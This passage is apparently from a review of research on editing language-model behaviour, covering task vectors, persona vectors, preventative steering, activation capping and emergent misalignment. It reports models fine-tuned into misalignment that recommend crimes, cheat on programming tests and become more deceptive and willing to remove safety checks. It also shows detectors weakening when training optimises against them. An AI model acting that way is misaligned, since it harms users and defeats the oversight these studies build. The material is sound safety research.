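Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured how much other accuracy an editor gives up as the edit gets stronger. Their edit isn't plain subtraction. They record how fine-tuning changes the match between a set of images and a set of captions, and then compute a single matrix for the model's last layer that produces the opposite change. Because the record contains no weights, they can take it from one model and apply it to another with a different architecture. All the models in the table are image classifiers, and the two controls are general sets of photographs. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

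| Edit | Removed task | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Cho's, from another model, half strength | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Park and Cho's, from another model, full strength | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Park and Cho's, same model, full strength | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Plain subtraction, same model, full strength | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |

The first half of the edit lowers the target task score by 23 points and the CIFAR-100 score by 1 point. The second half lowers them by another 12.2 and 3.5 points. Beyond full strength, the control scores fall about as fast as the target score. Close to complete erasure, removing the last 8 points from the target score lowers the control score by 25. Someone who only needs a behaviour to be rare can therefore remove most of it with little damage to other tasks, but ensuring that it never occurs does far more damage.

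Plain subtraction looks better than Park and Cho's edit on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-100. This casts some doubt on the earlier CLIP results, because Ilharco and colleagues and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues both used ImageNet as their control for image models. Park and Cho used task vectors from low-rank fine-tuning and fixed the strength in advance, so the same loss may not have occurred in the earlier experiments, but ruling it out would have required a second control.

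### Isolating a trait with two opposite fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model on flattering replies teaches it more than flattery. If the replies are long and cheerful, the task vector will contain length and cheerfulness too, and subtracting it will make the model curt. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger deal with this by fine-tuning the same model twice on small datasets, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. They subtract one change from the other:

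$$w = (\theta_{+} - \theta_0) - (\theta_{-} - \theta_0) = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

Suppose the flattering fine-tune changes two weights by (0.3, 0.5) and the blunt one changes them by (−0.3, 0.5), where the second weight controls the length of replies. The difference is (0.6, 0), so subtracting it from the model doesn't affect length. Like the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues used on activations, this difference cancels only what the two datasets have in common. If the flattering replies are also warmer, the difference still includes warmth.

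Fierro and Roger call the method contrastive weight steering. They subtracted a direction from the weights to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and added one to make a model misaligned. They also found that the method could partly reverse sycophancy and a loss of refusals that a model had developed while learning another task, and the model kept its gains on that task. Both weight steering and activation steering damage a model's general abilities when applied strongly enough, but weight steering often carried over better to situations unlike the training data before that damage began.

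One reason for the difference may be that the two kinds of edit can't produce the same changes. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning a block can change only the output $F(x)$ that the block adds to the residual stream, while steering after the block acts on the whole sum $x + F(x)$. Ordinary steering also adds the same vector for every input, whereas the effect of a weight change depends on the input and can therefore be strong where flattery is likely and weak elsewhere. This explanation of Fierro and Roger's results is a guess.

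### Restoring safety by addition

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Rishabh Bhardwaj, Do Duc Anh and Soujanya Poria tried to repair such models with a "safety vector". They fine-tuned a safe model to answer harmful requests, subtracted the resulting weights from the safe ones, and added the difference to the model that needed repair. The rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percent in models that had undergone parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent in those that had undergone full fine-tuning. The models kept most of what they had learned.

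This is good evidence that an editor can easily restore refusal, but weaker evidence about values. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests still represented the harm internally almost as strongly as before. If the damaged models here were similar, the safety vector only had to reconnect that representation to the models' existing habit of refusing.

### What a separate fine-tune can isolate

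An editor who wants to remove a disposition such as flattery from a finished model usually has no task vector for it. If the disposition formed during pretraining, the "before" weights are random numbers. If it formed during a company's long post-training, subtracting all of that training would give back the pretrained model, removing the habit of following instructions along with the flattery. So the editor has to fine-tune the model to show more of the disposition, subtract the resulting change in weights, and hope that the fine-tuned behaviour relies on the same mechanisms as the original.

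Subtraction can lower toxicity without removing its original source. Suppose that in the two-weight model from earlier, toxicity is the sum of the weights. It starts at 1.2, rises to 2.3 after the toxic fine-tune, and drops to 0.1 after subtraction. The first weight, which produced most of the original toxicity, has only moved from 1.0 to 0.9. Toxicity is low because the second weight is now −0.8 and cancels most of the first. In any context where the second weight has no effect, toxicity is back at 0.9. A test on ordinary prompts couldn't distinguish this outcome from real removal. Hase and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why fact edits succeed at the wrong layer.

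GPT-2's toxicity did come from pretraining, and subtraction reduced it by a factor of six, so subtraction can clearly change pretrained behaviour. The result doesn't show that the task vector contained the pretrained source of the toxicity, and the theory of weight disentanglement gives no reason to expect that it did. According to that theory, an editor can remove a model's skill at recognising traffic signs without affecting its skill at recognising dogs because no picture belongs to both tasks. But a disposition such as flattery has no separate set of inputs. It can appear in conversations about cooking, code or grief, where the model's other behaviour is supposed to stay unchanged.

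Later researchers have tried to be more precise by subtracting only part of an update, such as the persona component of a misaligned fine-tune, but this still requires a fine-tune to subtract from.

Fine-tuning an edited model can bring back the old behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering direction written permanently into their weights. Further fine-tuning sometimes restored much of the old behaviour, but it reversed only 0.4 percent of the edit on average, and never more than 2 percent. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Because the behaviour returned through changes other than a reversal of the edit, a developer could not have detected its return by checking that the edit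 was still in the weights. These edits came from activation steering, and subtracted task vectors might hold up differently.

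## Persona vectors and the limits of steering character

A persona vector requires only a description of a trait, whereas subtracting the trait from the weights requires first fine-tuning a model to show more of it. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tested it on three traits that developers would like to control: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

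### From a description to a direction

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the procedure. The developer writes a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model turns it into pairs of system prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. For each answer, the developer averages the residual stream over all the answer's tokens at some layer $\ell$. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means:

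$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Here $a_\ell^{(i)}$ is the average activation for answer $i$, $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, and $S^-$ is the set of answers that don't. The developer tries the vectors from several layers and keeps the one that changes behaviour most.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in much the same way, but they compared harmful requests with harmless ones. A persona vector for evil comes from comparing a model told to be evil with one told not to be, so it may partly represent playing a villain, which a well-behaved model also has to be able to do.

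The procedure fails if the model won't produce the trait when prompted. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B refused to produce evil answers when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were no evil answers to average over. A version fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent did produce them, and the researchers could then add the vector from that version to the original model.

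### Turning a trait up and down

Steering adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activations at every token. According to Lambert, a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Lambert also reports a study by Feng and colleagues, who computed a vector for each end of each of the five standard personality dimensions. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait rose almost linearly with $\alpha$.

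A negative $\alpha$ should suppress the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this for sycophancy and hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The unedited models scored 4 to 34 percent on the two traits, and steering brought the scores below 6 percent. Coherence stayed above 89 percent, except when the researchers steered Llama against hallucination at full strength, which reduced its coherence to 40 percent.

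These models had little of either trait to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering can suppress a strong trait learned in fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues note that Chen and Arditi recommend steering during fine-tuning instead in that case, because this preserves accuracy on MMLU.

A direction can also detect a trait without being useful for changing it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a direction that reliably indicated when a model was hallucinating, but steering along it did not correct any hallucinations. The experiment steered at only one layer and one token position, so a broader intervention might have worked.

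### Why adding a trait during training reduces it

In preventative steering, a developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that might make it evil adds the evil vector to the activations throughout training, then stops adding it when training ends. Counterintuitively, the resulting model is less evil than one trained without the vector.

To see why, suppose a model's activations average 1 along the evil vector, and the model fits the evil answers in the training data best when that value is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the value by 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the value is already 5, so training leaves it unchanged, and it drops back to 1 when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer adds 6 instead, the value starts at 7, training lowers it by 2, and it ends up at −1 once the vector is removed.

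Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5 7B in *Shifting the Gradient*. When they trained the model on strongly evil answers, gradient descent initially pushed its activations towards the evil vector. When they added the vector during training, at their usual strength of 2, gradient descent initially pushed the activations away from it. After three passes through the data, the model trained without the vector scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, and the one trained with it scored 33.3. Adding the vector at strength 9 lowered the score to 2.8. A random vector of the same size barely helped, so an arbitrary disturbance during training isn't enough to protect the model.

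Preventative steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues made a model evil with a short fine-tune, then trained it further on the same kind of data. When they added the vector during this further training, the model ended up 61 points less evil than when they didn't. This is the closest these experiments come to editing out a character trait, though the researchers had installed the trait themselves.

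To test whether the push along the vector matters, Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and altered only the training signal. They modified its component along the evil vector at every layer and token. These are the evil scores after one pass through the data:

| Training signal along the evil vector | Trained on evil answers | Trained on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
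| Forced to push away from evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to push towards evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

Forcing the signal either way had a very large effect, while doing the same along a random direction had almost none, so the vector causally influences what the model learns. However, forcing the signal towards evil also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it either way for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

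### Why blocking the direction is not enough

The last row of the table matters most for editing. The model became just as evil as before, even with no training signal along the evil vector at any layer. Training can change a model along thousands of other directions, and evil answers still fit the data better whichever directions produce them. The experiment shows that blocking the training signal along this vector doesn't stop the model from learning the trait. It doesn't prove that the trait moved to other directions, because changes to the weights can also shift activations along the vector indirectly.

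A developer might instead add a training penalty that grows the more the model's activations lie along the trait's direction. But if later layers can use several coordinates, training can reduce the penalty without removing the trait. For example, it can move flattery from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and adjust the later layers to use the second coordinate, which brings the penalty to zero while the model continues to flatter.

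Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied penalties of this general kind in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They identified that under such training a concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a nonlinear form that no single direction captures. In most of their settings, they could find the concept again by fitting a new linear detector to the trained model.

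The penalties did reduce the targeted behaviours, including sycophancy and cheating on tests, with little loss of ability. So a concept can remain inside a model that no longer acts on it. This makes the change less durable, because further fine-tuning would only have to reconnect the concept to behaviour, not teach it from scratch. Coalson and Hong's models learned to refuse along new directions each time the old ones were removed, which shows how readily training can produce the same behaviour in a different way.

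The original detector also becomes unreliable if training optimizes directly against it. When Fel and colleagues passed the training signal through a detector for cheating, the detector became much worse even though the cheating had stopped. The detector degraded less when they used its score only to reward or punish whole answers. A developer who trains against a persona vector should therefore compute a new one afterwards, though the new vector could still miss a nonlinear version of the trait.

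### Does the vector track the trait?

If a persona vector fully captured a trait, a model's position along it would show how much of the trait the model had learned. Some evidence for this comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which fine-tuned "student" models on number sequences written by a "teacher" whose system prompt gave it a trait. The students' activations shifted steadily towards the teacher's trait vector during training, even though the data consisted of numbers. When the teacher had a neutral prompt, the students' activations barely shifted in that direction.

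In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the unprotected evil model moved 5.7 units towards the evil vector. The preventatively steered model moved 7 units away from it, past the original model, but was still fairly evil, with a score of 33.3. A third model, whose training prompts included instructions to be evil, moved 2.2 units towards the vector and had almost the same evil score, 31.6. Someone who relied on the vector to measure the trait would have ranked the steered model as less evil than the original.

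Those scores also depend on the context. Some evil behavior remained after preventative steering, but most of it disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and testing. A tester who happened to use a different system prompt would therefore conclude that the method worked almost perfectly.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Grant and colleagues tested whether preventative steering blocks only the evil trait by writing all the evil training answers in capital letters. Ideally, a protected model would learn the capitals and not the evil. Without protection, the model's answers were 99.4 percent uppercase. With preventative steering at the usual strength, this fell to 50.8 percent, and at higher strengths the model hardly learned to use capitals. The steering that gives near-complete protection at strength 9 therefore also makes the model learn much less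 from the data.

Tang and colleagues looked for effects on safety. They fine-tuned models to hallucinate, with and without preventative steering, and then sent them requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, full steering | Hallucination score, full steering |
|---|---|---|---|
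| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector affected the models' compliance with harmful requests far more than it affected hallucination. MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect on compliance.

In this case the side effect was welcome. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged the models' refusals, and part of the effect was probably steering preventing some of that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences like these could be noise, but the drop from 91.2 to 6.3 percent is very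 unlikely to be noise.

### The assistant axis

Chen and colleagues' vectors each describe one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Assistant Axis* how a chat model's usual character relates to the others it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to ghost and trickster, and computed a vector for each role.

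They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70 percent of the variation among the roles, a small number compared with the thousands of dimensions in the residual stream. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and analyst. The default assistant was almost at the analyst end of this direction and nearer the middle of the others.

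Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the model's average activation when it acts as the default assistant minus its average activation when it plays other roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human name and life story. Strong steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

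Models can also drift along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations about code or writing, they stayed close to the assistant. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own consciousness, they moved away from it. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. But distance from the assistant is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

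To limit the drift, they used activation capping. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable value along it, the edit is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h^{\mathsf T}v - \tau,\ 0)$$

With $\tau = 3$, an activation that measures 4 along the axis stays at 4, and one that measures 1 is raised to 3. Projecting out the direction would set both to 0. Capping should do less damage because it doesn't change the activation when the model behaves normally, and otherwise moves it only to a value it often has anyway.

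Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. However, they chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on those same measures, so the results may be somewhat worse on new tests. They also replayed several long conversations with the chosen settings, and the capped models no longer encouraged delusions and isolation.

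Capping is useful, but it leaves the other characters in the model. Before capping, the role-play prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent cut would still let roughly 26 to 35 percent succeed. The cap also has to operate on every token, and anyone who controls the model can switch it off. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

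### Directions that form early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors well before the later stages of training, when developers teach a text predictor to act as an assistant. They computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in training. Early versions can't follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character called Alex.

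Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed sooner, since the method can only find them once a model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Most of the later reduction in their effect came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model shows them. If that is right, undoing a step of post-training can't remove an evil disposition from a chat model.

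The evidence that the vectors persist is good, but calling them "the same direction" slightly overstates it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. They may work because they partly overlap with the later vectors. In a second model, Apertus 8B, most vectors from pretraining also worked in the chat version, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

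The vector for evil appears 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining, which shows that the model can portray evil by then, not that it is disposed to act that way. A text predictor has to represent cruelty to continue a story about a cruel character. Removing the whole representation might leave the model unable to write a convincing villain or recognize a manipulative message.

### Prompts that respond and models that recover

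Average scores can hide how unevenly steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat using questions with two possible answers. Steering usually had the intended effect on average, but for many behaviours the effect varied widely between questions. Earlier work had found that steering can shift some answers in the opposite direction.

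Braun found two ways to predict how reliably a steering vector works. A vector is an average of many differences between pairs of examples, and it was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. If half the differences are (2, 2) and half are (2, −2), their average is (2, 0), which describes neither half well. A vector was also more reliable when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along it. Braun suggests that behaviours that can't be steered reliably have a nonlinear representation that one direction can't approximate. Braun used an old model, but the same checks take little compute to run on any persona vector.

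Some models also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models for practical explanations while steering them towards an unrelated topic. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while steered towards body positions, it began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant answer. In 3.8 percent of trials, Llama openly started again and improved its answer. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Instructing Llama to stop and return to the topic whenever it noticed itself straying raised its rate to 14.8 percent.

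The model reads what it has just written, which explains much of this. Even without steering, Llama corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time when the researchers started its answer with off-topic text. But its answers after a correction were better than this alone could explain. These experiments steered towards irrelevant topics, and a shift in character might be harder for a model to detect than a digression about body positions.

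GPT-OSS-20B showed resistance to a character edit. Its behaviour changed when researchers added the evil vector from a related, less scrupulous model, but refusals reappeared in its chain of thought. The text described the reasoning as heading towards something harmful, then returned to the rules. This resistance protected the model from a harmful edit, but it could also interfere with a beneficial one.

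### A handle and a mechanism

A persona vector may give control over a trait without capturing the full mechanism behind it. For example, one direction could switch flattery on and off without containing everything that flattery relies on. The mechanism is whatever makes the model flatter, lie or manipulate in ordinary use, including whatever determines which situations trigger the behavior.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) suggests how much of a trained change a steering vector can miss. It concerns answering from a supplied text instead of from memory, a simpler behaviour than character. Preference training raised the rate at which a model did this from 46.7 to 75.9 percent. Steering the model without this training raised the rate to 58.4 percent, or 40 percent of the gain from training. The rest may depend on other directions, or on changes that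 vary with the question, which a fixed vector can't reproduce.

The vectors also don't correspond neatly to the traits they are named after. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, adding the evil vector during training protected a model against learning sycophancy, but a sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. This result and the hallucination vector's large effect on responses to harmful requests suggest that the traits share some internal mechanisms.

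To find the mechanism behind a trait, an editor would therefore have to do more than turn the trait up and down. They would have to remove the vector from a model that shows the trait without prompting, then test whether the trait disappears across situations and stays gone. It may also help to start from a model that has gone wrong instead of a written description of the trait. Researchers did this when they found a "toxic persona" feature in models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training.

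## A feature that controls emergent misalignment

A persona vector is derived from a description of a trait, whereas the toxic persona feature was found by looking for what had changed inside models that had already become misaligned.

### Insecure code and broad harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o chat model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model praised dictators and recommended crimes.

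To measure misalignment, the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. Of the answers to eight selected questions, 20 percent were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of the answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

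The most important control used the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version caused far less broad misalignment, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. The fine-tuned model's behaviour seems to depend on whether the context suggests malice, as it does when a programmer slips security holes into someone's project without saying so, but not when a teacher writes the same holes for a class.

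The control comparison is less clear in other models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on both datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is real, but insecure code is a fairly unreliable way to produce it.

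Most later experiments therefore use bad advice. Edward Turner and colleagues built test models by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and stayed coherent 99 percent of the time. Turner and colleagues even produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one change to a single weight matrix.

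Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things, to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

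Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer, which carries much less information than 6,000 written examples of bad behaviour, yet these models became misaligned too. The researchers took this as a hint that training was drawing on something already in the model. Some of the models also mentioned another character in their chain of thought, such as a "bad boy persona".

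### Comparing 2.1 million features

To find what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer while the model processed a sample of its pretraining data. This produced 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They used the same SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, so that each feature had the same direction in both models.

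Their next step was to run both models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers and compute the change in each feature's average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged these changes over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers, ranked the features by how much they had risen, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature's activation can rise because the feature causes misalignment, or because misaligned answers contain more of what it represents. To tell these apart, the researchers added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became. For the most promising directions, they adjusted the strength to get as much misalignment as possible while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent. They ended up with ten features that could make the original model misaligned when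 added and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

The features are numbered by how much they rose. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment was number 10, and the other nine on the final list ranked between 31 and 573. A developer who suppressed only the few features that rose most would have missed all ten.

The SAE was trained on pretraining data, so if one of its features controls misalignment after fine-tuning, fine-tuning didn't have to create that feature's direction. But the method would miss any new direction that fine-tuning did create, so it can't show that misalignment comes only from features the model already had.

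### The toxic persona

Feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in which the user tells the model to play a character. Adding the feature to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because it is consistently associated with one kind of character.

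Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the models trained on insecure code and on bad advice, so the edit passes the test of effect. But the limit of 10 percent incoherent answers is a loose test of selectivity. A model could stay coherent and still lose the ability to write dialogue for a murderer, the kind of text on which this feature is normally active.

The feature was also good at detecting misalignment. Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the change in its activation could perfectly separate the misaligned ones from the aligned ones using a single prompt. This is less impressive than it would be on new models, because they had chosen the feature partly by looking at some of these same models. However, comparing just one misaligned model with the original was enough to identify the most relevant features.

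Two further results suggest that the feature responds to something the misalignment test misses. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose noticeably once 5 percent of the examples were bad, but misalignment scores became non-zero only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero for misalignment too, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks, and the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparison model that didn't cheat.

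This makes the feature a promising early warning, but it would be a poor way to confirm that an edit worked. Subtracting the feature lowers its activation regardless of how the model behaves afterward.

### Different features, different harms

Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and ironic descriptions of what not to do. The remaining three involve fiction or first-person writing. The persona features' directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, but they are clearly distinct.

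The features also have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods. Adding the feature for sarcasm and satire made it state more falsehoods. The fine-tuned models differed in similar ways. Those trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activations on two sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice had higher activations on a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a wish for control or violated someone's privacy.

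Wang and colleagues compared these patterns across many categories of harm and found that no fine-tuned model's pattern matched the one produced by steering any single feature. So the toxic persona feature strongly controls misalignment but doesn't account for all of it. Subtracting it might stop a model from recommending bank robbery but not from giving false medical information.

A single misalignment score could easily hide this. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, in 8 open models that they fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They removed test questions from the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards, their score is

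$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise in deception from 50 to 70 percent scores 0.4, because it covers 40 percent of the distance to the worst possible rate.

Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 percent of those pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. There were probably so many ties because many models had a rate of zero. If so, dozens of models would have passed the usual test, even though some of them had become considerably more deceptive or discriminatory. The misalignment rate was still a fairly good measure of the overall amount of change, correlating at 0.84 with the average over all eight behaviours.

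Results in the same experiments varied widely with the starting model. Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565, although it also lost some general ability, which may explain part of the score. Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual architecture, much of which their LoRA adapters didn't touch, limited what the fine-tuning could change.

### Steering four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other researchers can't check Wang and colleagues' experiment directly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models and improved it by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. Features that become more active simply because the training data is about medicine do so in both models, so the comparison cancels them out.

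They then read descriptions of the top features, picked 25 to 39 per model that seemed related to misalignment, and steered with each. These are the results, again allowing at most 10 percent incoherent answers for steering:

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering (%) | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
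| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3 | 26.7 |

(The last column gives the highest rate across the three fields of training data. The paper's own summary lists lower maximums for Llama and Qwen.)

The best feature in Gemma 3 is normally active on attempts to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" one, so it is a close counterpart of the toxic persona. In the three smaller models, the researchers also steered with 50 features picked at random from those that had risen most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so picking features by meaning helps. But only about a fifth of the features chosen by meaning worked, and again, how much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered.

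In Gemma 2, subtracting one feature associated with megalomaniac declarations reduced misalignment to about 1 percent, whichever field the model had been trained on. Surprisingly, though, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to remove it across fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when the fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on that same feature. A model may have several mechanisms that can produce bad behaviour, and an experimenter can activate one that fine-tuning never used. The maze network's corner vector also worked when added but not when subtracted.

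Adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well. In Llama, restoring a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent in the model trained on medical advice. In Gemma 2, restoring a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5 to 1.3 percent. These edits make a model behave well, but they are hard to describe as removing a bad disposition, because they leave the harmful features in place and strengthen competing ones. Models trained on bad security advice responded least to either kind of steering.

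Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found many villains from fan fiction, stories of domination, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 pages that most activated a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But training on these human-written pages didn't produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned up the text and added matching user questions. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages produced misalignment in up to 10.8 percent of the trained model's answers. A rise in a persona feature is therefore not enough by itself to misalign a model. One explanation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning has to connect an existing character to the role of assistant, and that generated answers do this more efficiently than web pages.

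### One direction or several

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a single direction without an SAE. They took a misaligned model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. They did this for models trained on different datasets and found nearly the same direction each time. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers.

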